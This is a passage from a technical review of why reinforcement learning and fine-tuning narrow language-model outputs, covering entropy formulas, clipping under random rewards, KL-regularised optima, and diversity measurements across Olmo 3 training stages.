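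The two studies may have tested different steps of the derivation. Yu and colleagues calculated the covariance over the full vocabulary, which suggests they used the actual logit changes. The other group used advantages, so their test also depends on the assumption that logits change in proportion to advantage. They suspect the theory fails at this assumption, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent and the training software used a different optimiser. If so, the first formula would be sound, while the versions with advantages would be a rough guide to the direction of entropy over a whole run.

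The derivation also assumes a separate logit for every token in every context. In a neural network, all contexts share the same parameters, so reinforcing one response changes the probability of others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* writes the change in a response's log-probability as a sum over the sampled group. Each sampled response contributes in proportion to its advantage and to the overlap between its gradient and the gradient of the response whose change is being calculated. If failed responses have large gradients that overlap strongly with those of all the others, every sampled response, including the correct ones, can lose probability.

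The lost probability must then go to texts outside the sample. Such updates could help explain the late rises in entropy in that study. By the study's proof, entropy increases whenever the covariance between a response's log-probability and the rate of change of that log-probability is negative.

### A few tokens account for much of the change

Reinforcing most tokens in a response hardly changes entropy, because their probability is already close to 1. When a token has a probability of 0.98 and two alternatives have 0.01 each, reinforcing it lowers entropy by 0.003 nats per unit of *η* times advantage, about a fiftieth of the effect at 0.7. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) analysed a million tokens from chains of reasoning and found that only a minority had high entropy. These often appeared where the reasoning could continue in different directions. Low-entropy tokens were often word endings,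 fragments of code or parts of mathematical expressions.

Cui and colleagues measured the concentration at the first step of a Qwen2.5-7B run. For each sampled token, they subtracted the batch averages from its log-probability and advantage, then multiplied the two differences.

| Tokens with the highest values | Mean value |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
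| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All tokens | 0.003 |

The top half of tokens averages 0.152 and all tokens together average 0.003, so the bottom half must average about −0.146. The overall tendency to narrow is the small difference between two large, opposing effects that nearly cancel. The top 0.2% of tokens alone add about 0.006 to the batch average, so without them it would have been slightly negative.

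The highest values almost certainly belong to improbable tokens in wrong answers. A log-probability can't be above zero, so it can exceed the batch average by at most the average entropy. With eight responses per problem, the largest possible advantage is 2.65. A token in a correct answer could therefore reach 5.65 only if average entropy were above 2.1 nats, far above the values usually logged in training. An improbable token's log-probability can be much further below the average, and multiplying that negative difference by a negative advantage gives a positive value. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that the positive values were more concentrated in a few extreme tokens in failed responses than in successful ones.

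These updates make improbable tokens even less probable because the response failed. This is the part of the mechanism that looks most like learned avoidance of low-confidence outputs, but the same tokens would become more likely if the response were correct.

The values in the table give very rare tokens a lot of weight because log-probability has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues' measure limits the influence of a rare token, but it also shows a small fraction of updates accounting for a large share of the total effect. The largest increases in entropy often involved connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", while the largest decreases involved formulaic or answer-oriented words such as "find", "values" and "final".

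Experiments that change the updates provide more direct evidence. Cui and colleagues' remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, alter the updates for only 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens, yet they changed how entropy developed throughout training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only the entropy-expanding updates, it kept or gained entropy but learned less from the reward. A model trained with only the contracting updates improved quickly at first, then lost its entropy and explored less. In these runs, the updates that narrowed the policy also produced much of the early learning.

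### Which distribution does the objective prefer?

The covariance formula describes one step, so it doesn't show where training would end if it ran to completion. For RL with a KL penalty, the end point has an exact formula. The objective for a policy *q* is its expected reward *r* minus *β* times its KL divergence from the reference model, where the KL divergence is the average of log(*q*/*π*_ref) over responses drawn from *q*. The best policy over whole responses *y* is:

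*π*\*(*y*) ∝ *π*_ref(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

The objective is the average of *r* − *β*·log(*q*/*π*_ref). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into a constant minus *β* times the KL divergence of *q* from *π*\*. That divergence is zero when *q* equals *π*\* and positive otherwise, so only *π*\* maximizes the objective.

Dividing the formula for one response by that for another gives their odds:

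*π*\*(*y*₁)/*π*\*(*y*₂) = [*π*_ref(*y*₁)/*π*_ref(*y*₂)]·exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*)

Under the ideal policy for a reward with a KL penalty, two correct answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model produced one three times as often as the other, the ideal policy does too. The penalty therefore doesn't create variety, and a method that started out 100 times less likely than an equally rewarded one stays that way.

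When *β* is small, small differences in reward have a large effect. With *β* = 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148, so two responses that started out equally likely end up at 99.3% and 0.7%. Only the ratio of the gap to *β* matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing *β* by ten. GX-Chen and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, argue that collapse can be built into the objective. The formula shows one way this can happen. If rewards differ by much more than *β*, the policy that maximises the objective is nearly deterministic, and training longer or exploring more won't make it varied.

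RLVR typically gives all correct answers the same reward, so the ideal result is less drastic. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as *β* shrinks towards zero, *π*\* approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In his example, a model assigns probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18% to three correct responses and 25% to each of two wrong ones. Filtering raises the correct ones to 20%, 44% and 36%. Entropy falls by a third, from 1.57 to 1.05 nats, although the correct responses keep their relative odds. Filtering alone does not explain why real training loses more entropy than this.

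### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

Dymetman points out that, without a KL penalty, a model earns the maximum reward whether it always gives the same correct answer or gives any mixture of correct answers. But the training algorithm can still make one correct answer more likely than the others on the way to that maximum.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how policy gradient changes the odds between two outcomes. They give each outcome its own logit and treat training as a continuous process with no sampling noise:

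d/d*t* log(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = *pᵢAᵢ* − *pⱼAⱼ*

Two correct answers earn the same reward and have the same positive advantage, so the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other. For example, suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10%, and a single wrong answer 60%. Solving the equations shows that the odds between the correct answers grow from 3 to 1 to 8 to 1 by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and to 24 to 1 by the time it is right 99% of the time.

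The narrowing in this example comes from how plain policy gradient maximises expected reward. Natural policy gradient maximises the same expected reward, but it raises the logits of both correct answers equally and leaves the odds at 3 to 1. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse is a structural consequence of maximising expected reward and doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm. Their abstract also gives a different rule, in which the log of the odds changes in proportion to the difference in reward. Under that rule, the odds between equally rewarded answers wouldn't change.

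They also say that a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse. But with equal rewards, any positive *β* makes the original odds of 3 to 1 the unique optimum, so the penalty changes the end point as well as slowing the drift. Their criticism is more persuasive about practice, because a small *β* pulls only weakly towards that optimum, and much RLVR work sets *β* to zero.

In their simplest experiment, a policy moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded peaks. GRPO concentrated most of the policy's probability on one peak, even though the objective included an entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred (inverse probability scaling) led the policy to cover all four.

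Dymetman attributes the drop in entropy to limits on what the network can represent. The filtered model gives exactly zero probability to every wrong answer, which a softmax policy can't do, and a network may not be able to come close while keeping all the correct answers. Training then selects among imperfect policies, and a small *β* makes accuracy count far more than closeness to the reference model.

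His example compares two such policies for the five responses above. One is right 93% of the time and almost preserves the balance between the correct answers. The other is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single response. Based on his figures, the second, narrower policy scores higher on the objective whenever *β* is below about 0.064, even though lowering *β* would ideally bring the policy closer to the filtered model. Dymetman's account depends on networks reaching accurate but narrow policies more easily than accurate and varied ones. That is plausible, but he illustrates it with small examples rather than measuring it in a large model.

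The same limit affects how a model chooses between solution methods. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%, and *β* is 0.02. If the model could learn to drop the failed attempts at each method, the KL-regularised optimum would favour the better method by only 9 to 8. If it can change only how often it uses each method, the success rates act as the rewards, and the 0.1 gap between them raises the odds to 148 to 1. So a modest difference in reliability can nearly eliminate a good method if the model can't tell in advance which attempts will fail.

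Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration on one strategy if the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to *β*. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. The result follows from the same exponential formula and doesn't apply when the best strategies are tied.

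Their main theorem is that, without such a penalty, GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability put nearly all of a prompt's probability on one strategy, provided that accuracy stays between 0 and 1. This takes far fewer steps than there are tokens in a response. The proof requires the inverse of the learning rate to be much larger than the response length but much smaller than its cube. Ordinary settings satisfy this. For example, Cui and colleagues' learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ has an inverse of 2 million, which lies between 1,000 and 1,000³ for a response of 1,000 tokens.

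Such rapid concentration is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' GRPO models, which kept roughly 90% or more of their breadth of correct strategies. But the two papers define strategies differently. Huang and colleagues group responses by how their gradients interact, while Yu and colleagues group them by mathematical method. The two definitions should still overlap, because Huang and colleagues found that, in one model's correct solutions, responses using the same method were much more strongly linked in training than responses using different methods. The high retention would also mean less if the original models used little more than one method per problem.

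Huang and colleagues argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate, so collapse ends in a sudden loss of accuracy. They observed such drops in two model families with five training recipes, including versions with a KL penalty. But accuracy in Cui and colleagues' runs levelled off as entropy approached zero, and Yu and colleagues' GTPO models kept most of their accuracy with almost no entropy left. Huang and colleagues allow for occasional runs that don't collapse, since their theorem holds only with high probability.

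The theories make different predictions about two methods that are equally reliable and earn equal rewards. If reward gaps cause the collapse, both methods should survive in their original proportions under a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues' equation predicts that, without a penalty, the method that was more common before training will crowd out the other. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that one method should dominate even when both are equally reliable. An experiment would have to match the methods closely, because at *β* = 0.02 even a one-percentage-point difference in success rate could multiply the odds of using the more reliable method by 1.65.

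## Do outputs narrow even where the reward teaches nothing?

Researchers have found that models' outputs narrow in two cases where the reward carries no information about which answers are good. In one, the training program assigns rewards at random, and the result depends on clipping, a part of the training algorithm. In the other, the model never answers a question correctly, so all its responses to that question get the same score. This suggests that narrowing doesn't come only from learning which answers are good.

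### What clipping blocks

GRPO took its clipping rule from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both usually make several updates from the same batch of samples. For each sampled token, they track the ratio *ρ* of its current probability to its probability when the model generated the batch. Each update tries to increase:

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*_low, 1 + *ε*_high)·*A*)

*A* is the advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. *ε*_low and *ε*_high are often both 0.2.

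When *A* is positive, the expression stops growing once *ρ* passes 1.2, so the sample no longer raises the token's probability. Researchers call this upper limit clip-high. When *A* is negative, the sample stops lowering the probability once *ρ* falls below 0.8, the limit called clip-low. Neither limit has any effect in the first update on a batch, when every ratio is 1.

The limits are proportional to each token's probability, so they mostly restrict unlikely tokens. A token at 5% reaches the upper limit at 6%, but a token at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. Clip-high therefore mainly limits how much probability unlikely tokens can gain, and clip-low mainly limits how much they can lose.

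Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this does to entropy. Their derivation extends the covariance formula with one term for each limit. With random rewards, a token's advantage has nothing to do with its probability, so the covariance is zero and only the clipping terms remain. For natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at one position is then, to first order, proportional to:

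*P*_low·(*S*_low − *H*) − *P*_high·(*S*_high − *H*)

*P*_low is the probability that a token drawn from the current policy lies beyond the lower limit, and *S*_low is the average of −log *π* over such tokens. *P*_high and *S*_high are the same quantities for the upper limit. Entropy is the average of −log *π* over all tokens, so if the clipped tokens are less likely than average, each bracket is positive, and then clip-low raises entropy and clip-high lowers it.

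For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 have an entropy of 0.39 nats. The least likely token has a −log *π* of 3.22, so its bracket is +2.83. The most likely token has a −log *π* of 0.11, so its bracket is −0.29, and clipping it would have the opposite effect to clipping the least likely one.

The result therefore depends on the most likely token staying within the limits. Park and colleagues prove that, after one update from one sample, it very probably does if it holds nearly all the probability. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen's, this means roughly 98.7%. When they measured Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% of positions after 360 steps.

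The proof covers most positions, but these have little entropy to lose. It doesn't cover positions where the model has several plausible options, so the evidence for narrowing there comes from experiments.

### Training on random rewards

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, assigning each response's reward by coin flip. They sampled eight responses per problem and made 16 updates from each set of samples. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell. Loosening clip-high raised entropy and loosening clip-low lowered it, as the theory predicts.

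Entropy also fell in Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 models with about 1 billion parameters. In the Qwen model, it fell when the program rewarded 30% or 70% of responses instead of half, and when the program drew rewards from a normal distribution. The two limits still showed opposing effects with a small KL penalty. Park and colleagues plot these changes but don't give figures for their size.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

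Park and colleagues measured the size of the effect in another experiment, though with real rewards. They took saved checkpoints and batches from Qwen2.5-3B runs, made one ordinary update, and copied the resulting model and optimiser. From these copies, they made the second update with no clipping, with clip-high alone, with clip-low alone, and with both. Clip-high lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and clip-low raised it by about 0.0006, for a net fall of 0.0009 nats.

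That is small for one update, but 200 updates with the same effect would remove 0.19 nats of entropy, as much as Verma's search model had at the start of training. The effect probably varies over a run, so this total is only a rough estimate. The experiment also used a real network and a standard optimiser, which reduces some of the doubts about the simplified derivation.

One reason clip-high outweighs clip-low may be that limits of plus and minus 20% aren't symmetrical for a softmax. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% rise is a change of 0.18 and a 20% fall is 0.22, so increases reach their limit sooner.

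The theory also explains why the rounding error that Petrenko and colleagues found lowers entropy. The error stops probability increases too early, which strengthens clip-high, and stops decreases too late, which weakens clip-low.

Clipping explains only part of the collapse under real rewards. When Park and colleagues removed clip-high and kept clip-low at 0.2, entropy rose with random rewards but still fell with real ones. The two runs used models of different sizes, but the contrast fits the covariance formula, in which informative rewards lower entropy even without clipping. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of GRPO, finds that clipping doesn't change the main direction of training when steps are small. With random rewards there is no main direction, so the small effect of clipping becomes visible.

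To check that the effect depends on pretraining, Park and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on a model with random weights. Its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats over 30 passes through the data. They attribute this to the model's nearly uniform token probabilities, whereas a pretrained model concentrates probability on a few tokens. But a nearly uniform distribution is already close to maximum entropy, where small changes in probability hardly affect entropy, whatever their cause. The control shows that clipping needs an uneven distribution to have this effect, but it's weak evidence for the rest of the explanation.

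### Does sampling noise narrow a policy by itself?

Without clipping, random rewards still move the probabilities around. The moves cancel to first order, but a smaller, second-order effect remains. Chen and colleagues calculate the expected change in entropy from one unclipped update as approximately −*c*·Φ·*η*², where *η* is the step size, *c* is a positive constant that depends on the group size, and Φ depends on how uneven the policy is. For two options with probabilities *β* and 1 − *β*:

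Φ = 1 + (1 − 2*β*)·log(*β*/(1 − *β*))

At an even split, Φ is 1 and noise lowers entropy, because any move away from an even split reduces it. When one option has 95% of the probability, Φ is −1.65 and noise raises entropy on average. The effect changes direction when the more likely option has 82.4%.

Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, using 64 sampled responses to each. Φ was negative for 358 questions, which fits the rise in entropy they saw without clipping. So noise from random rewards doesn't explain the narrowing in these experiments, and in this model the noise probably counteracted it.

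Noise can narrow a policy when the reward separates right answers from wrong ones but treats all right answers alike. Suppose a model gives each of two correct answers 40% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. About 72% of groups of eight responses will contain both right and wrong responses, with one correct answer appearing more often than the other by chance. Training then reinforces the more frequent answer more. Under plain policy gradient, the gap in probability between the two correct answers then tends to grow, as Sinha and colleagues' equation shows.

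*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this narrowing in a simulation with three correct tokens. Even when all three started equally likely, GRPO collapsed to one of them, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a simplified setting with a few options, several of them correct, GRPO without a KL penalty eventually settles on a single option with probability 1, provided the learning rate is small enough.

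*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion, because in its analysis GRPO preserves the relative odds of correct answers on average. But nothing restores those odds after a batch shifts them by chance, so they can still drift. *Rate or Fate?* compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage spreads through a small population by chance. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so sampling four times as many responses halves them.

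In all these cases, the model can stop giving a good answer even though it has no reason to avoid it. The reward teaches the model which answers are wrong, but not which correct answer to keep.

### Why do random rewards sometimes raise test scores?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on random rewards produced large gains on MATH500 for Qwen-Math models but not for several other model families. It attributed the gains to clip-high, which favours responses that are already likely under the model and might therefore bring out existing knowledge without the rewards teaching anything new. Chen and colleagues review the dispute over this result.

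Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found signs that Qwen-Math had seen MATH500 problems before, and suggested that the training reinforced memorised solutions. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, found that random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes hurt, and attributed the reported improvements to features of the algorithms and tests. But they used one-fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate, a different dataset and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, so the results aren't directly comparable.

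Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping, using Shao and colleagues' settings except for the prompt. Scores on MATH500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clip-high produces the gains. The runs with clipping that improved reached about 70% however tight the limits were.

They also trained a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the updates became unstable around step 150. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no steady improvement with or without clipping. In one unclipped run, the model's score and entropy both rose, so scores can rise under random rewards without the outputs narrowing.

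Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that clipping is too weak to matter for learning. They calculate that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. But this comparison ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part raises a response's probability as often as it lowers it, so its effects largely cancel over time. A small correction that mostly goes one way can add up, as it does in their own entropy results. The comparison between clipped and unclipped runs is better evidence for their conclusion.

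They offer another explanation, based on how much advantage correct responses lose when rewards are random. If *n* of *G* responses are correct, the expected loss is *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if 8 responses are correct and 3 if 12 are, so a strong model loses less. However, this loss equals all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct responses, so their expected advantage is zero. The formula may explain why random rewards disturb strong models less, but it can't explain why those models improve.

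Their case against memorisation is also incomplete because it relies on QwQ, which comes from the same developer as Qwen, and on the distilled Llama model. They call the Llama family uncontaminated in one place, but write elsewhere that this model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH500. The disagreement is about why test scores rise, which remains unclear, but Park and colleagues and Chen and colleagues agree that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards.

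### Fewer answers to unsolved questions

Outputs also narrow on questions for which training provides no reward signal. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared the answers a model gives during RL with those its base model gives over the same number of samples. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, with an easier training set of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and a harder one of 3,840 problems from the DAPO dataset.

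In each pass through the problems, the training run samples *n* responses to every question, so after *T* passes it has collected *nT* responses per question. Song and colleagues compared these with *nT* responses per question from the unchanged base model. They counted how many questions the training run and the base model each solved at least once, and how many different final answers each gave, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same.

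During RL training, the model solved questions faster than the base model at first but ended up solving fewer. It also produced fewer different answers per question, and this gap was even larger on questions for which every answer so far had been wrong. Song and colleagues show the gap in graphs but don't state its size. Even with many samples, the base models averaged fewer than 50 different answers per question.

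When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the group gives no reward signal. If training on one question didn't affect others, the model would therefore keep answering unsolved questions exactly as the base model does. Song and colleagues conclude instead that the loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones.

Clipping can't be the cause, because Song and colleagues made only one update from each batch, which kept every probability ratio at 1. Their objective included a KL penalty, which also acts on unsolved questions, but it pulls the model back towards the base model, so it should have preserved variety.

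In the comparison on unsolved questions, each curve probably covers the questions that its own model hadn't solved yet. If so, the two curves cover different sets of questions, which could explain some of the gap. RL may also have removed malformed answers that counted as different in the base model's total, and losing those would be an improvement.

The count of solved questions avoids the first problem because it covers the whole training set. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model would still answer each unsolved question as the base model does, so RL would on average solve as many questions as the base model with the same number of samples. The early lead and the later shortfall both show that training on some questions affects others. Lower accuracy on the remaining questions could also cause the shortfall, so the shortfall alone doesn't show that the model's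 answers became less varied.

Narrowing probably spreads through the network's shared parameters, so that training which makes the model more certain about one algebra problem can also make it more certain about similar problems it can't solve. Theories that treat each question separately leave this out. In *Rate or Fate?*, for instance, if a question gets some correct responses, its wrong answers tend to become equally likely during training, because the model samples the most common mistake most often and training therefore penalises it most often. The theory predicts no change for a question that gets no correct responses.

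### Do these results rule out a goal?

When rewards are random, every response has the same expected reward, so the reward does not teach the model to avoid particular answers. Entropy still fell when clipping was on. A narrower policy therefore does not by itself show that RL has taught a model to avoid low-confidence outputs.

The experiments don't rule out such avoidance in ordinary training. An informative reward lowers entropy by a different mechanism, and it also gives the model information about which answers fail. It could therefore sharpen token probabilities and also teach the model a rule for handling doubt. Random rewards can't test for such a rule because they remove the information the model would need to learn it.

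Some of the models in these experiments had already gone through instruction tuning, where they may have learned to hedge or to choose safe answers. Clipping favours whatever is already likely, so random-reward training could strengthen these habits even though the reward doesn't teach them.

Narrowing could also spill over from solvable to unsolved problems through a learned habit. If responses to solvable problems succeed more often when they choose a method early and follow it through than when they keep switching, RL could teach the model to commit to the first plausible approach on any problem. On unsolved problems, this habit would produce fewer different answers, as would a general sharpening of token probabilities. The habit would amount to a goal of avoiding errors only if the model committed more or less readily depending on how bad an error would be.

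To separate sharpening from a habit of committing, one could lower the base model's sampling temperature until it gives as few different answers to solved questions as the RL-tuned model does. If it then also matches the RL-tuned model on unsolved questions, general sharpening is enough to explain the spillover. If the RL-tuned model still gives fewer different answers to unsolved questions, or abandons fewer approaches partway through, training has probably also changed how it works through problems.

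## Does training on human preferences narrow outputs in the same way?

Most published entropy curves come from maths and code, where a program checks the answer, but people mostly suspect learned caution in chat models, which developers train on human preferences. Part of the mechanism is the same for both. Under the covariance formula, RLHF also lowers entropy whenever the reward model tends to favour tokens that were already likely.

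RLHF usually keeps a KL penalty, which limits narrowing, but its reward model can have the opposite effect. A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so training can go on choosing among answers that are all good, whereas a group of correct solutions under a checker produces no updates. If a reward model scores four good answers at 0.80 and four others at 0.81, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the gap into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four answers were wrong and four right.

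A reward model also scores one response at a time, so it can't reward a policy for varying its answers. Suppose a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true. If it imitates text, it might answer "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest, an entropy of 0.50 nats. A developer would usually want it to answer "probably" every time, which has zero entropy. In this case entropy falls while hedging increases, and the new answer is arguably better.

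### The model that liked 97

The idea that RLHF collapses a chat model's outputs became popular in 2022 because of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. A researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety company, noticed that the model gave nearly the same answer every time to prompts that allow many answers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, it replied that there was no one answer to that question.

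The reply about bugs looks like learned caution. One reader suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model a stock reply to contested questions, which it also gave to questions with a plain answer. If so, the hedge was a likely string and isn't evidence that the model was uncertain about bugs. The researcher thought the model behaved more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator of text on such prompts.

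The researcher, like many others, had blamed RLHF, but published a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 differently. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, so it had learned to imitate selected texts. RL may still narrow outputs, however. In an earlier accident at OpenAI, researchers trained a GPT policy too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

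In early 2023, other researchers at Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, and found that it didn't settle on 97. Across four prompts asking for a random number, the base model didn't consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty had kept the RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's.

That result corrected the story about 97, but it is weak evidence about RLHF in general. The test used only a few prompts and measured the entropy of a single token, the number itself. A policy that ends every story at a wedding could still have ordinary token entropy, because there are many ways to word the events leading up to it. One user found text-davinci-003 much narrower than its predecessor when writing poetry.

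ChatGPT's jokes varied even less. When researchers had it produce 1,008 jokes in 2023, over 90% were among the same 25 jokes. One possible explanation, which resembles learned caution, is that a model that processes tokens can't tell whether a new pun works when heard, so it keeps to jokes it can reliably identify as jokes.

RLHF could favour the old jokes without any such judgement. If the model can't distinguish its good new jokes from its bad ones, a lower average reward for new jokes is enough to shift probability to the old ones, as with solution methods that differ in reliability. If new jokes received higher rewards on average, the same training would make the model's outputs more adventurous.

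### Which training stage loses the variety?

The confusion over text-davinci-002 shows why it matters to compare models before and after each training stage. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example answers, with models after RLHF. It measured variety among responses to the same prompt and among responses to different prompts. The RLHF models generalised better to new kinds of input, but their outputs were less diverse. A model that loses variety across prompts answers different requests in similar ways, which can't be detected by measuring entropy at any one prompt.

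*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs, using models fine-tuned under controlled conditions. It finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, which supports the objection to judging text-davinci-003 by the entropy of one token. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) find that the effective number of plausible next steps during generation shrinks with alignment training and often shrinks further as a response goes on.

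*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. It studies 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. The Think and Instruct versions went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RL with verifiable rewards. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to RL.

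For each prompt in 15 tasks, the team sampled 16 outputs and measured how far apart they were in meaning, using numerical representations of the texts. They removed the Think models' reasoning first, so the results cover only the final answers. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
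| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT accounts for most of the loss of diversity in both the Think and Instruct versions, and preference training adds much to it only when the model still has diversity to lose. DPO removed 37% of the diversity that the Instruct model had left after SFT, but only about 11% of what the Think model had left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the updates, which are smaller in a model that has already narrowed because the preferred and rejected responses are both close to its usual answer.

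They attribute the steep loss in Think to its SFT data, about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models. The Instruct data came from more sources. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment changed only the data. Instruct's SFT also started from the finished Think SFT model, so its figure of −38 includes a 24-point recovery from an already narrowed model. DPO here is also not a pure test of human preferences, because a GPT model judged some of the Instruct pairs.

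RL-Zero's 93% average seems to conflict with the entropy collapse that other teams found in RLVR. But much of that average comes from tasks that the training didn't reward. On story writing, RL-Zero was about as diverse as the base model and won only about half of its comparisons with it, so training had barely changed its stories. RL could narrow outputs sharply on tasks it rewarded directly. On GSM8K, Instruct's RL stage removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero's variety on that test also came with much lower accuracy, 50% to 61% compared with 93% for Think.

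Some of the lost variety was in incorrect outputs, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained among the correct outputs. The share was 57% to 64% on maths and under 10% on one of the two coding tests.

The loss of variety was large for stories, which have no correct answer to filter by. The effective number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. For the Think model's stories, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another. Researchers who log token entropy could easily miss this kind of narrowing.

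Even diversity measures based on meaning can miss some of the narrowing. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* tracks the emotional arcs of stories and the types of opening they use. Both still became more uniform under training methods designed to preserve diversity.

To test whether the Think models' answers are narrow because the models reason first, Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning. Accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on six tests with checkable answers, but diversity stayed about the same on nearly every task. The narrowing was therefore already in the learned distribution of answers and didn't depend on written reasoning.

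### Does supervised fine-tuning always narrow?

Two other papers support the conclusion that much of the loss of diversity happens before RL. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* finds that pass@1 improves during SFT on reasoning tasks while pass@*k* falls quickly, and that later RL doesn't restore it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes mode collapse to fine-tuning data that is much less varied than the pretraining data, and reports that the collapse worsens as models grow.

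*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety in a model's outputs with that in the target data and finds that models can be too diverse as well as too uniform. Fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target from either side, contrary to the claim that SFT is biased towards collapse.

These findings are compatible if SFT mostly copies the spread of its data. A model that imitates two teachers with similar habits becomes narrow, but one that imitates many different writers may not. The disagreement is partly about what to compare the model with. A model can match narrow fine-tuning data perfectly, which is a success compared with that data but a collapse compared with the base model.

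### A reward that favours the familiar

Preference training adds a cause of narrowing that is absent when a maths checker supplies the reward. If raters like familiar text, the reward model learns to score it higher, and a policy trained to maximise that reward should write more conventionally. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the raters' preference typicality bias and links it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily read text as truer and better.

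They write the reward for a response *y* as its real usefulness plus a bonus for being typical:

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + *α*·log *π*_ref(*y*)

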